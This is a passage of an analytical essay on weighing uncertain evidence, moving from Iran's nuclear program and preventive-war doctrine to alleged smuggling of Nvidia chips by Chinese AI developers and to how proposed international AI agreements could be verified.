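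The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025 they had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). By November 2026 they could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material from peaceful use. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and that the agency planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

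An attacker who can no longer monitor a program well has more reason to fear it. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that Iran is secretly rebuilding, and US agencies see no sign of it. If the agencies would detect such work 80% of the time, the probability falls to 8%. If they would detect it only 40% of the time because the inspectors have gone, it falls only to 20%. Officials willing to strike again at 10% or more would do so in the second case but not in the first.

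The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. In March Gabbard told senators that US agencies had no indication Iran had begun rebuilding its enrichment program before the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Iran now refuses to resume normal inspections as long as the United States threatens to attack it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026). The Business Times notes that attacks have twice followed IAEA findings, and that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Other states may now hesitate to admit inspectors for the same reason, which would make inspections, the most useful alternative to force, harder to arrange.

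### The one percent rule

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported the best-known argument for acting on a very low probability. After September 11, 2001, CIA officers told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met bin Laden. By Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

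Cheney's rule, as Suskind reports it, sets a 1% threshold for every response, which implies that missing a real threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the threat is a nuclear bomb in a city, that is easy to believe when the response is to question two scientists or search a laboratory, but much harder when the response is a war, because a false alarm then also kills thousands of people.

The rule also fails when there are many suspicions. A government that acted on a hundred separate 1% threats would, on average, be wrong about 99 of them. Troops sent after one threat would not be available for the others, and the government could not rank the threats because the rule treats them all as certain.

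A state that knows its enemies will attack on a 1% suspicion has little reason not to seek weapons. In the earlier example, five clean searches in a row still left about a 1% probability of a hidden program, down from 50%. If that much cooperation would barely protect it, a state might decide it would be safer with the bomb.

### Preventive war under uncertainty

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) defends a less extreme position with a formal model of two states. One state can invest in weapons that will later shift the balance of power, and the other can attack before that shift happens. If the second state can see every investment, it can credibly threaten war, so the first state never invests and peace holds. If investments can stay hidden, the first state may be tempted to keep a weapon secret until it is finished, and the second may attack without conclusive evidence. War becomes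 more likely as information gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the cost of war.

In an essay on the blog The Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro apply this to Iraq, which they call the "paradigmatic application" of the one percent doctrine. They argue that American leaders expected small losses from a war in 2003 and a very large loss if Iraq got the bomb. North Korea did have a nuclear program, but the United States did not attack because North Korea's conventional weapons could do enormous damage to it and its allies in a war. These comparisons work like thresholds for action, in which the expected losses from war matter as much as the evidence.

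The model's weakness is that it takes the leaders' costs and beliefs as given. Debs and Monteiro admit that it cannot explain why the Bush administration thought a nuclear Iraq would change so much. The model can therefore show that the invasion was consistent with the administration's beliefs, but not that those beliefs were reasonable. David Lake, a political scientist who debated them on The Duck of Minerva, blames the war partly on bias and self-delusion. He argues that the administration did not get the best information about the war's cost and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programs.

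The information could also have improved, because inspectors had returned to Iraq before the war. Debs and Monteiro call the inspection results ambiguous, but a few more months of inspections would probably have made them clearer.

The same reasoning led Debs and Monteiro to oppose attacking Iran. They thought a limited strike would be costly, would probably not end the program, and might even speed it up. The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Gabbard's testimony in 2026 suggests Iran did not rush to rebuild its enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran can say where its uranium is.

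### A fixed standard of proof

Some people would avoid these calculations by requiring the same level of proof before any attack, as criminal courts do before any conviction. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Civil courts in many countries ask only which side is more likely to be right, which suits cases where both mistakes are about equally bad.

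A standard of evidence set in advance is harder for leaders to bend. Without one, leaders who want a war can always lower their threshold for acting by imagining worse consequences of missing a real threat. A fixed standard also lets other governments predict what would provoke an attack.

The weak premise is that the harm from acting wrongly and the harm from wrongly failing to act are always in about the same proportion. A court that acquits a guilty defendant usually leaves one dangerous person free, but a government that misses a weapons program may face a nuclear-armed enemy for decades. A fixed standard also gives states a reason to stop just short of it. Iran could enrich uranium for years without giving proof that it had decided to build a bomb, possibly because it had not decided.

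Who bears the burden of proof also matters. Before the 2003 war, the United States demanded what Debs and Monteiro call "incontrovertible evidence" that Iraq had disarmed, so doubt counted in favor of attacking. Many international lawyers reject preventive attacks however probable the threat, because the UN Charter allows a state to use force on its own only in self-defense against an armed attack.

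Governments could keep a high, fixed standard of evidence for using force and set flexible thresholds for everything else. That would have delayed the strike on Al-Shifa while still allowing governments to collect more soil samples. It would also have required Israel to wait in 2007, and a government that sees a threat to its existence is unlikely to accept that.

### Tying confidence to consequences

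Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, thought part of the problem was how agencies present their estimates. According to Treverton, he suggested after the 2007 estimate on Iran that they link their confidence in each judgment to its consequences. One version was a pie chart of everything the government would like to know, with bigger slices for more important questions and a mark on each slice showing how much the agencies knew. "Is Iran enriching?" would have been a bigger slice than "Is Iran weaponizing?" Another was a graph with an event's likelihood on one axis and its importance on the other.

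Treverton supports the idea, arguing that the agencies usually favor probability over consequences. He says analysis of competing hypotheses does too, because it is used only to find the most likely explanation. He cites Friedman and Zeckhauser, who reviewed 379 declassified estimates and found just one that set out several outcomes side by side with rough probabilities. That estimate, from 1990, covered the crisis in the Soviet Union and gave the most likely of its four scenarios no more space than the others.

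Hadley's chart would have helped readers of the 2007 summary, many of whom overlooked enrichment entirely. But an official can't tell from the size of a slice how sure to be before acting. A question can be important because a miss would be terrible, because a false alarm would be, or both, and the official needs to know which.

The proposal also assumes that analysts can rate consequences without letting them affect the probabilities. Analysts of Iraq failed to do this in 2002, when they leaned towards the worst case. Suppose an analyst thinks a program is 30% likely but writes 60% to be safe, and an official has already lowered the threshold for acting from 60% to 40% for the same reason. The official will act on the report, although the analyst's real estimate is below even the lowered threshold. It is safer for officials to set the thresholds and for analysts to estimate the probabilities.

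## Chinese AI developers: restricted chips and military links

Blacklisting a company does much less harm than bombing a reactor, so a government can reasonably do it on weaker evidence. US officials have had to decide whether to blacklist several Chinese AI developers, which they suspect of obtaining American chips that export rules keep out of China and of working for the Chinese military. The best known is DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled the technology industry in January 2025. That month, the US Commerce Department blacklisted another developer, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

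Suspicions that a company smuggled chips and that it works for the military need separate evidence. A company with no military customers might smuggle chips because they train AI models faster, and a military contractor might manage with chips it bought legally. As with Iraq's aluminum tubes, the secrecy of a purchase is weak evidence of its purpose.

### What counts as a restricted chip

The restricted chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train and run AI models, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia. US rules on them have changed several times, so an analyst has to know which chips a company has, when it got them and where they are.

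| Nvidia chip | Could a Chinese company get it without breaking US rules? |
|---|---|
| H100 | No, since October 2022 |
| H800, made for the Chinese market | Yes, until the US restricted it in 2023 |
| H20, a weaker chip | Yes, with an interruption in 2025 |
| H200 | Since January 2026, with a license |
| Blackwell series (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) | Not by import, but apparently by renting it abroad |

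The first four chips belong to an older generation called Hopper.

The last row describes a lawful way for Chinese companies to use the best chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with China, complained in a 2026 report that no US rule stops Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centers. It cited press reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider.

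### DeepSeek's account and its accusers

DeepSeek reported that training V3, its 2024 model, took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. About 2,000 chips could do that in two months, and DeepSeek could have bought that many before the 2023 restriction. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, found the same figure in Nvidia's internal records, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*. Nvidia's staff had probably copied it from DeepSeek's technical report, which contains the same sentence that Moolenaar quotes from the records. Their acceptance of the figure is still weak evidence for it, because Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek make the training more efficient and might have noticed an implausible number.

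Even an accurate figure for V3 would leave open what other chips DeepSeek had. Its accusers have made several claims about them.

- In April 2025 the House committee concluded in a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, that the company had trained models on restricted Nvidia chips.
- In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced chips illegally.
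- In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources for a more specific story. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centers in other countries, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China.

PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives the number of chips in The Information's story as 2,000 to 2,300. DeepSeek reportedly denied using Blackwell chips and said it was training its next model on H800s and chips from China's Huawei. Nvidia called smuggling through "phantom data centers" far-fetched and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it.

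These replies are weak evidence. DeepSeek would deny smuggling whether or not it had done it. Nvidia earns money from the suspected sales and may be liable if it ignored warnings, so it too would probably doubt the story either way.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

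They gave four reasons to think the number was large. Two of these were that China has a long history of smuggling American technology, with few penalties, and that Chinese developers badly want Nvidia's chips, since only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips. The history and the demand help set a base rate, but neither is a sign that any particular shipment took place.

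The other two reasons are closer to direct evidence. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per single-card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

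CNAS called the listing data patchy and probably unreliable. Traders have a reason to exaggerate their stock, and two who buy from the same distributor may both advertise the same chips. Listings also show what traders hoped to sell at one moment, while the estimate covers chips that arrived over a year. A Chinese start-up founder had also told reporters that more than 100,000 H100s were in the country. That matches the marketplace total, but the two figures may not be independent, because the founder may have been repeating market gossip.

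To estimate a national total from these fragments, the researchers simulated two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers outside China. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large volumes from server makers or chip companies, and send part of each order to China. The computer picks a value for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, calculates the total, and repeats this many times.

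The range is so wide because errors in the inputs multiply. If 20 front companies each order 5,000 chips and divert half of them, the total diverted is 50,000. If all three inputs are twice as high, it is 400,000, and if all three are half as high, it is 6,250. More simulation runs can't narrow the range without better information on the inputs, and CNAS warns that its figures extrapolate from known cases.

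In one of those cases, Singapore police raided 22 locations in early 2025 and arrested nine people over servers with Nvidia chips. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud and said the case involved $390 million in transactions. In its account, the House committee names a shell company, Luxuriate Your Life, as the false end user but does not name any AI developer as the buyer.

Later estimates are higher and less clear. *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), from the partisan outlet Blaze Media, reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that 290,000 to 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China through 2025. *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, attributes a figure of about 2 million for 2024 and 2025 to Epoch. The two figures may cover different things, so neither is a safe basis for a calculation.

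### From a national total to one company

An estimate of chip smuggling into all of China can help set the starting probability that one company has smuggled chips. Suppose smugglers deliver chips in orders of 2,400, like the one above, and each order is equally likely to go to any of 200 buyers in China.

| Smuggled chips in 2024 | Orders of 2,400 | Chance that a given buyer received at least one |
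|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 4 | 2% |
| 140,000 | about 58 | 25% |
| 300,000 | 125 | 47% |

A leading AI developer needs such chips more than most buyers and can better afford them, so its real chance of having them is probably higher than the table suggests. But an estimate that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips doesn't show that DeepSeek has any, because it doesn't identify the buyers. CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%, so most of the new capacity probably came from other sources.

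### Which reports share an origin

By spring 2026, the accusation that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips had appeared in many places, but it came from few sources. Bloomberg and PhoneArena relayed The Information's reporting. The House committee also cited The Information, and added that a Trump administration official had "confirmed" the chip use to Reuters in February 2026. The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them.

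The official gave a new location for the chips, which suggests a separate source, perhaps secret intelligence. But outsiders can't check that or tell whether the State Department official of 2025 drew on the same source. It is safer to count all unnamed American officials as one source and The Information's sources as another. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the Inner Mongolia site. This is separate evidence that the site exists, but the company would need engineers there whatever chips it held.

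The House committee's 2026 report also cites the committee's own earlier report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, for the statement that DeepSeek trained on restricted chips. Counting both reports as separate evidence would therefore count one investigation twice.

Most of the accusers have interests of their own. The committee was using its findings to argue for six bills. The Trump administration has had the opposite interest, since it approved H200 sales to China in January 2026 and has tried to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. That may make an official who accuses DeepSeek more believable, unless the official opposes the policy and spoke to reporters to undermine it. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with DeepSeek, have accused it of training its models on their models' answers without permission. If they are right, DeepSeek has shown that it is willing to get round American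 restrictions, but this is not evidence about chips or the military.

### Traces in the published models

Much better evidence on the chips came from DeepSeek's own files in November 2026. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI employee Will DePue, examined the weights of Chinese AI models. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, and DeepSeek and several rivals publish theirs.

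Before training starts, a program fills the weights with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. The GPU divides this work among its cores, so the position of each number depends on how many cores the chip has. Training overwrites most of these numbers, but a few survive, for example in the rows for words that never appeared in the training data. The researchers searched for the combination of seed and chip that would reproduce the surviving numbers.

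According to the Russian news report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), researchers found matches with Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. They repeated the process for one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a real B300 chip. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit and came close on another 16, while an H100 reproduced none.

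Chance can't plausibly explain hundreds of exact matches. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. That test is limited evidence that the method is reliable, because a method that failed one time in twenty would still have a 29% chance of getting all 24 right.

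The main alternative explanation is a specially configured chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The researchers ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for the other five models. Using the AMD chip would not clear the companies, because US rules also restrict its export to China, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

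The result for the older model, V3, only weakly supports DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 could not, which is consistent with that statement. But the H800, H100 and H200 leave identical traces, so the match would be just as good if DeepSeek had used smuggled H100s. The result does rule out Blackwell chips, though nobody had seriously alleged that DeepSeek used them for V3.

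The researchers also acknowledged limits to the V4 finding. The traces show which chip created the starting numbers, but a developer could in principle create them on one machine and train on another. The traces can't show where the chips were or who owned them. The table uses invented starting probabilities to show how much the traces change the judgment about V4.

| How DeepSeek got the computing power | Starting probability | Chance of Blackwell traces | Probability afterwards |
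|---|---|---|---|
| Used only older or Chinese chips | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Rented Blackwell chips abroad | 35% | 95% | 58% |
| Smuggled Blackwell chips into China | 25% | 95% | 41% |

The traces nearly rule out the first explanation. They also make DeepSeek's reported denial very unlikely to be true, if V4 is the model the company was describing. Smuggling becomes more likely only because the first explanation is now less likely. The odds of smuggling versus renting are still 5 to 7.

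Which of those two explanations is right depends on where the chips were, and the public evidence on that still comes from unnamed sources. If an official would 60% of the time say the chips were in Inner Mongolia when they were there, and 20% of the time when they were not, the official's statement raises the probability that they were there from 41% to about 68%. That would justify a closer investigation but would be far from proof.

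Outsiders have only partly checked the study. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified the results, but he did not name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue's background matters less than an official's would, because the model weights are public and skeptics can rent the same chips and repeat the tests.

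The researchers also estimated that DeepSeek needed about 3,000 Blackwell chips to train its larger V4-Pro model. This is close to The Information's figure of 2,000 to 2,300, but the estimate depends on guesses about how long and how efficient the training was, and the researchers were not confident in it.

### What prosecutors have shown

Court cases have greatly strengthened the evidence that large chip-smuggling networks exist. In December 2025, one defendant pleaded guilty in an operation that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers relabeled the chips with a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) cites a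 Bloomberg report of another arrest over $300 million of servers.

At $50,000 to $70,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 36,000 to 50,000 chips. If the charge is true, one group may have diverted several times as many chips as the low end of CNAS's range for the whole country. The comparison is rough, since the servers may have shipped over more than one year and their price includes more than the chips.

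The Super Micro case also weakens Nvidia's reply to The Information. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used dummy servers and false documents to deceive auditors. The Information described a different scheme, but both depend on satisfying an inspector before moving the real equipment, so Nvidia had less reason to call such a scheme far-fetched. The allegation also weakens Nvidia's defense of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US and Singapore governments are investigating. Nvidia has defended Megaspeed's data centers as legitimate, partly because Nvidia representatives visited them, but a visit is weaker evidence if smugglers can fill a room with dummy servers.

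In November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, organized the letter (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026), which adds no finding against the company.

None of the six smuggling cases that the House committee summarized in 2026 names an AI developer as the buyer. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, cited US intelligence in accusing Moonshot AI of using banned chips, but he gave the public no way to check the claim. The Blackwell traces in Moonshot's Kimi K3 support his claim that the company used the chips, but they don't show how it got them.

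The public evidence that Zhipu holds restricted chips is thinner than the evidence on DeepSeek. The newest Zhipu models that Unemployment Labs examined carry Hopper traces, which are consistent with both lawful and restricted chips. Zhipu says in a job advertisement that it trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips (Epoch AI, *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, 2026). In Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models, Zhipu was the only notable developer whose disclosures mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips. But a blacklisted company has good reason to use Chinese chips and to advertise the fact, and Epoch's best guess is that Chinese developers rarely use them for the first, largest stage of training big models.

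### Signs of military work

The State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 also said that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The evidence included more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the armed forces and related organizations.

The number is weak evidence of military ties. DeepSeek publishes its models, so an army hospital or a military college can download one without the company's help or knowledge. If the models of 90% of military contractors appear in such records, and so do those of 75% of equally popular developers with no military work, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Counting mentions doesn't help much either, since a popular free model may appear in many tenders without its developer's involvement.

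Moolenaar's letter has the same weakness. He wrote that the Chinese military later used models that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve, but a military could use any good open model, including an American one. He also acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped in 2024. That admission is more believable because it goes against his argument.

The table sorts the usual signs by how often an ordinary Chinese AI company would show them. The entries are judgments, because nobody has counted how many companies show each sign.

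| Sign | Would an ordinary developer show it? | Value as evidence of military work |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese law obliges it to assist state intelligence | Always | None |
| Military units use its published models | Often, if the models are good | Very little |
| Its researchers trained at, or write papers with, military universities | Fairly often in engineering | Little, unless the research is on weapons |
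| It sells general cloud or AI services to a military customer | Sometimes | Moderate |
| Its staff adapt models for a military unit under contract | Rarely | Strong |

The House committee's broader argument falls in the first row. The committee wrote that under Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages private companies to cooperate with the armed forces, the military systematically absorbs capabilities that companies acquire abroad. Even if this is right, it applies to every Chinese AI company, so it doesn't distinguish DeepSeek from the others.

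The official may have had evidence of the last kind. "Supported" could mean that DeepSeek's engineers worked directly for the military, which would nearly settle the matter, or that soldiers used its free software. Nvidia told Moolenaar that China's military has "more than enough domestic chips" and would not depend on American ones. That may be true, but it is about the military's need for chips, not DeepSeek's customers.

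The two suspicions are connected in one respect, because the 2026 rules bar Nvidia from selling H200s to companies that assist the Chinese military. Moolenaar concluded that sales to supposedly civilian buyers would "inevitably" break this condition. An analyst can't be more certain that a sale to DeepSeek would break it than that DeepSeek assists the military, however sure they are that it has smuggled chips.

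### Blacklists as evidence

A company's blacklisting by officials can look like independent confirmation that it does military work. The two most important blacklists are the US Commerce Department's Entity List and the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", also called the 1260H list. US companies need a license to supply anyone on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department will probably refuse it. The 1260H list mainly bars companies from US military contracts and damages their reputation.

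The Pentagon's list poorly separates military contractors from ordinary companies. The department added Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, so China's three largest publicly traded internet companies are now on it. According to Business Today's *US escalates pressure on China*, nearly any Chinese company operating in the United States could qualify under the reasoning about military-civil fusion. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that a company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, to be listed. A developer with no American business could therefore do secret military work and still fall outside the list.

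Politics also affects the timing. In February 2026, before a presidential summit in Beijing, the Pentagon posted a version of the list that dropped two memory-chip makers, then withdrew it within minutes. The June version restored both companies, though no one had reported that they stopped and restarted military work in between.

The Entity List is also incomplete. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the government had not published the listing by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). More than 100 other companies were also waiting, as the administration tried to avoid raising tensions with China. DeepSeek's absence is therefore almost no evidence in its favor. The committee's approval is some evidence against it, although the members may have relied on the same intelligence as the State Department official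 who made the accusation that year.

Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. The Commerce Department said the company's AI research advanced China's military modernization, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department's reason could apply to a company that builds military systems or to one whose general research the military finds useful. The House committee later cited Zhipu's listing as a model for acting against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The precedent shows that the Commerce Department has the legal authority to do so, but it is not evidence of what those three companies do.

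Alibaba said there was "no basis" for its place on the Pentagon's list, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*, and Baidu also rejected its designation. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of unreasonably suppressing Chinese companies. John McEntee, a lobbyist for Tencent, argued that the Pentagon's logic would also make Ford and General Motors American military companies. He is paid to make that case, but the list's defenders still need to explain how an ordinary large company would fare under the same test.

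A lawsuit usually supports a company's denial better than a press statement does, because a company that sues risks having to show a court its records. The Pentagon briefly removed Hesai, a maker of sensors for self-driving cars, from its list of companies it says assist China's military after Hesai sued, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*. Alibaba has threatened legal action. If companies with military contracts sue half as often as those without, a lawsuit would halve the odds that the accusation is true, although a company may also sue over the Pentagon's procedures without contesting the facts.

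## Applying the methods to ambiguous AI programs

A Chinese developer that smuggles Nvidia chips breaks an American export rule, but no treaty with the United States limits what it may build with them. Analysts therefore can't yet call an AI program prohibited the way they can a secret reactor. At their September 2026 summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold AI talks in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

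### What an agreement might forbid

Researchers and companies have proposed very different kinds of limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one of the most detailed agreements in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute fears that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. Under the agreement, states would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those that use more than 10^22. They would also ban some research, and forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would have banned it.

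In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" on training frontier (the most capable) models. Two of them wrote in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that it might last ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, depending on the safeguards in place, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a law that would make companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.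 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright.

| Proposal | A violation | What inspectors would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Too large a training run, too many unmonitored chips, or banned research | Where the chips are, what they compute, what researchers work on |
| Hardwired pause | Making training-capable chips or training a new frontier model | What factories make and what large groups of chips do |
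| OpenAI | Building a system more capable than the safeguards justify | How capable the model is and how well its developer can monitor it |
| Amodei | Skipping an assessment or, possibly, a waiting period | When work began and which model helped |
| Sanders and Casar | Building superintelligent AI | How capable the system is |

Some of these violations would leave almost no sign. A company that broke Amodei's waiting period would use the same staff and computers to do the same work it could legally do a month or two later.

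### What hidden computing would leave behind

A secret AI project needs chips, electricity, buildings, money, skilled people, data and algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these by how specialized they are and how much physical space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses. High-end AI chips are specialized and, in large numbers, bulky, so they are the best thing to count.

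Chips are also easier to count because so few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave roughly a million chips, which they take as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

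This limit depends on the known owners being able to account for their chips. An analyst may know that a company bought 100,000 chips without knowing which buildings they are in. Epoch's separate catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the world's leading chips, although it was never meant to include smaller sites. The limit is also very loose. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, about half the peak rate that Baker and colleagues use, a million of them would reach 10^24 operations in 17 minutes.

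Buildings and electricity give tighter bounds. A million H100s would draw about 1,000 megawatts (MW), which would be very hard to hide. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of smaller sites with the time each site would need to reach the limit Scher and colleagues proposed.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to perform 10^24 operations | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|
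| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one open-source test, a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. So a satellite search that finds nothing is good evidence against a 10,000-chip site that nobody has tried to hide, but almost no evidence against a 1,000-chip site. If a state tries to hide its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

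Checking for a breach of the hardwired pause would be easier. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written in Mint by members of the group behind the pause, says that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A state could hardly hide that many chips, so it would have to convince others that they were only running existing models. The dispute would then be about what the chips were for, as it was with Iraq's aluminum tubes.

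A building that looks suspicious can have an innocent use. A cooling tower beside a small building is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. But among a million such buildings, that would be 30,000, far more than the likely number of secret data centers. An analyst could check electricity records for a load that stays constant day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have constant loads.

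For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. This works well for new chips, but for chips already sold, inspectors would depend on owners' declarations and whatever intelligence agencies could find.

### Staff and informants

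Banned research would be harder to detect than a banned training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study that found about half of the technical advances behind two leading models had required the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher considers a group of chips that small effectively undetectable.

People are a better source of evidence here. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the most capable models, so agencies could notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. Governments could also reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them a share of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

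A lack of reports from insiders is also evidence against a secret project, and it is stronger when more people know the secret. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 200 members has an 87% chance of at least one report in a year, while one with 20 members has only an 18% chance. A year without reports therefore multiplies the odds that a 200-person project exists by 0.13, but the odds that a 20-person project exists by 0.82. If AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects, secret projects will need fewer people and a lack of reports will be weaker evidence.

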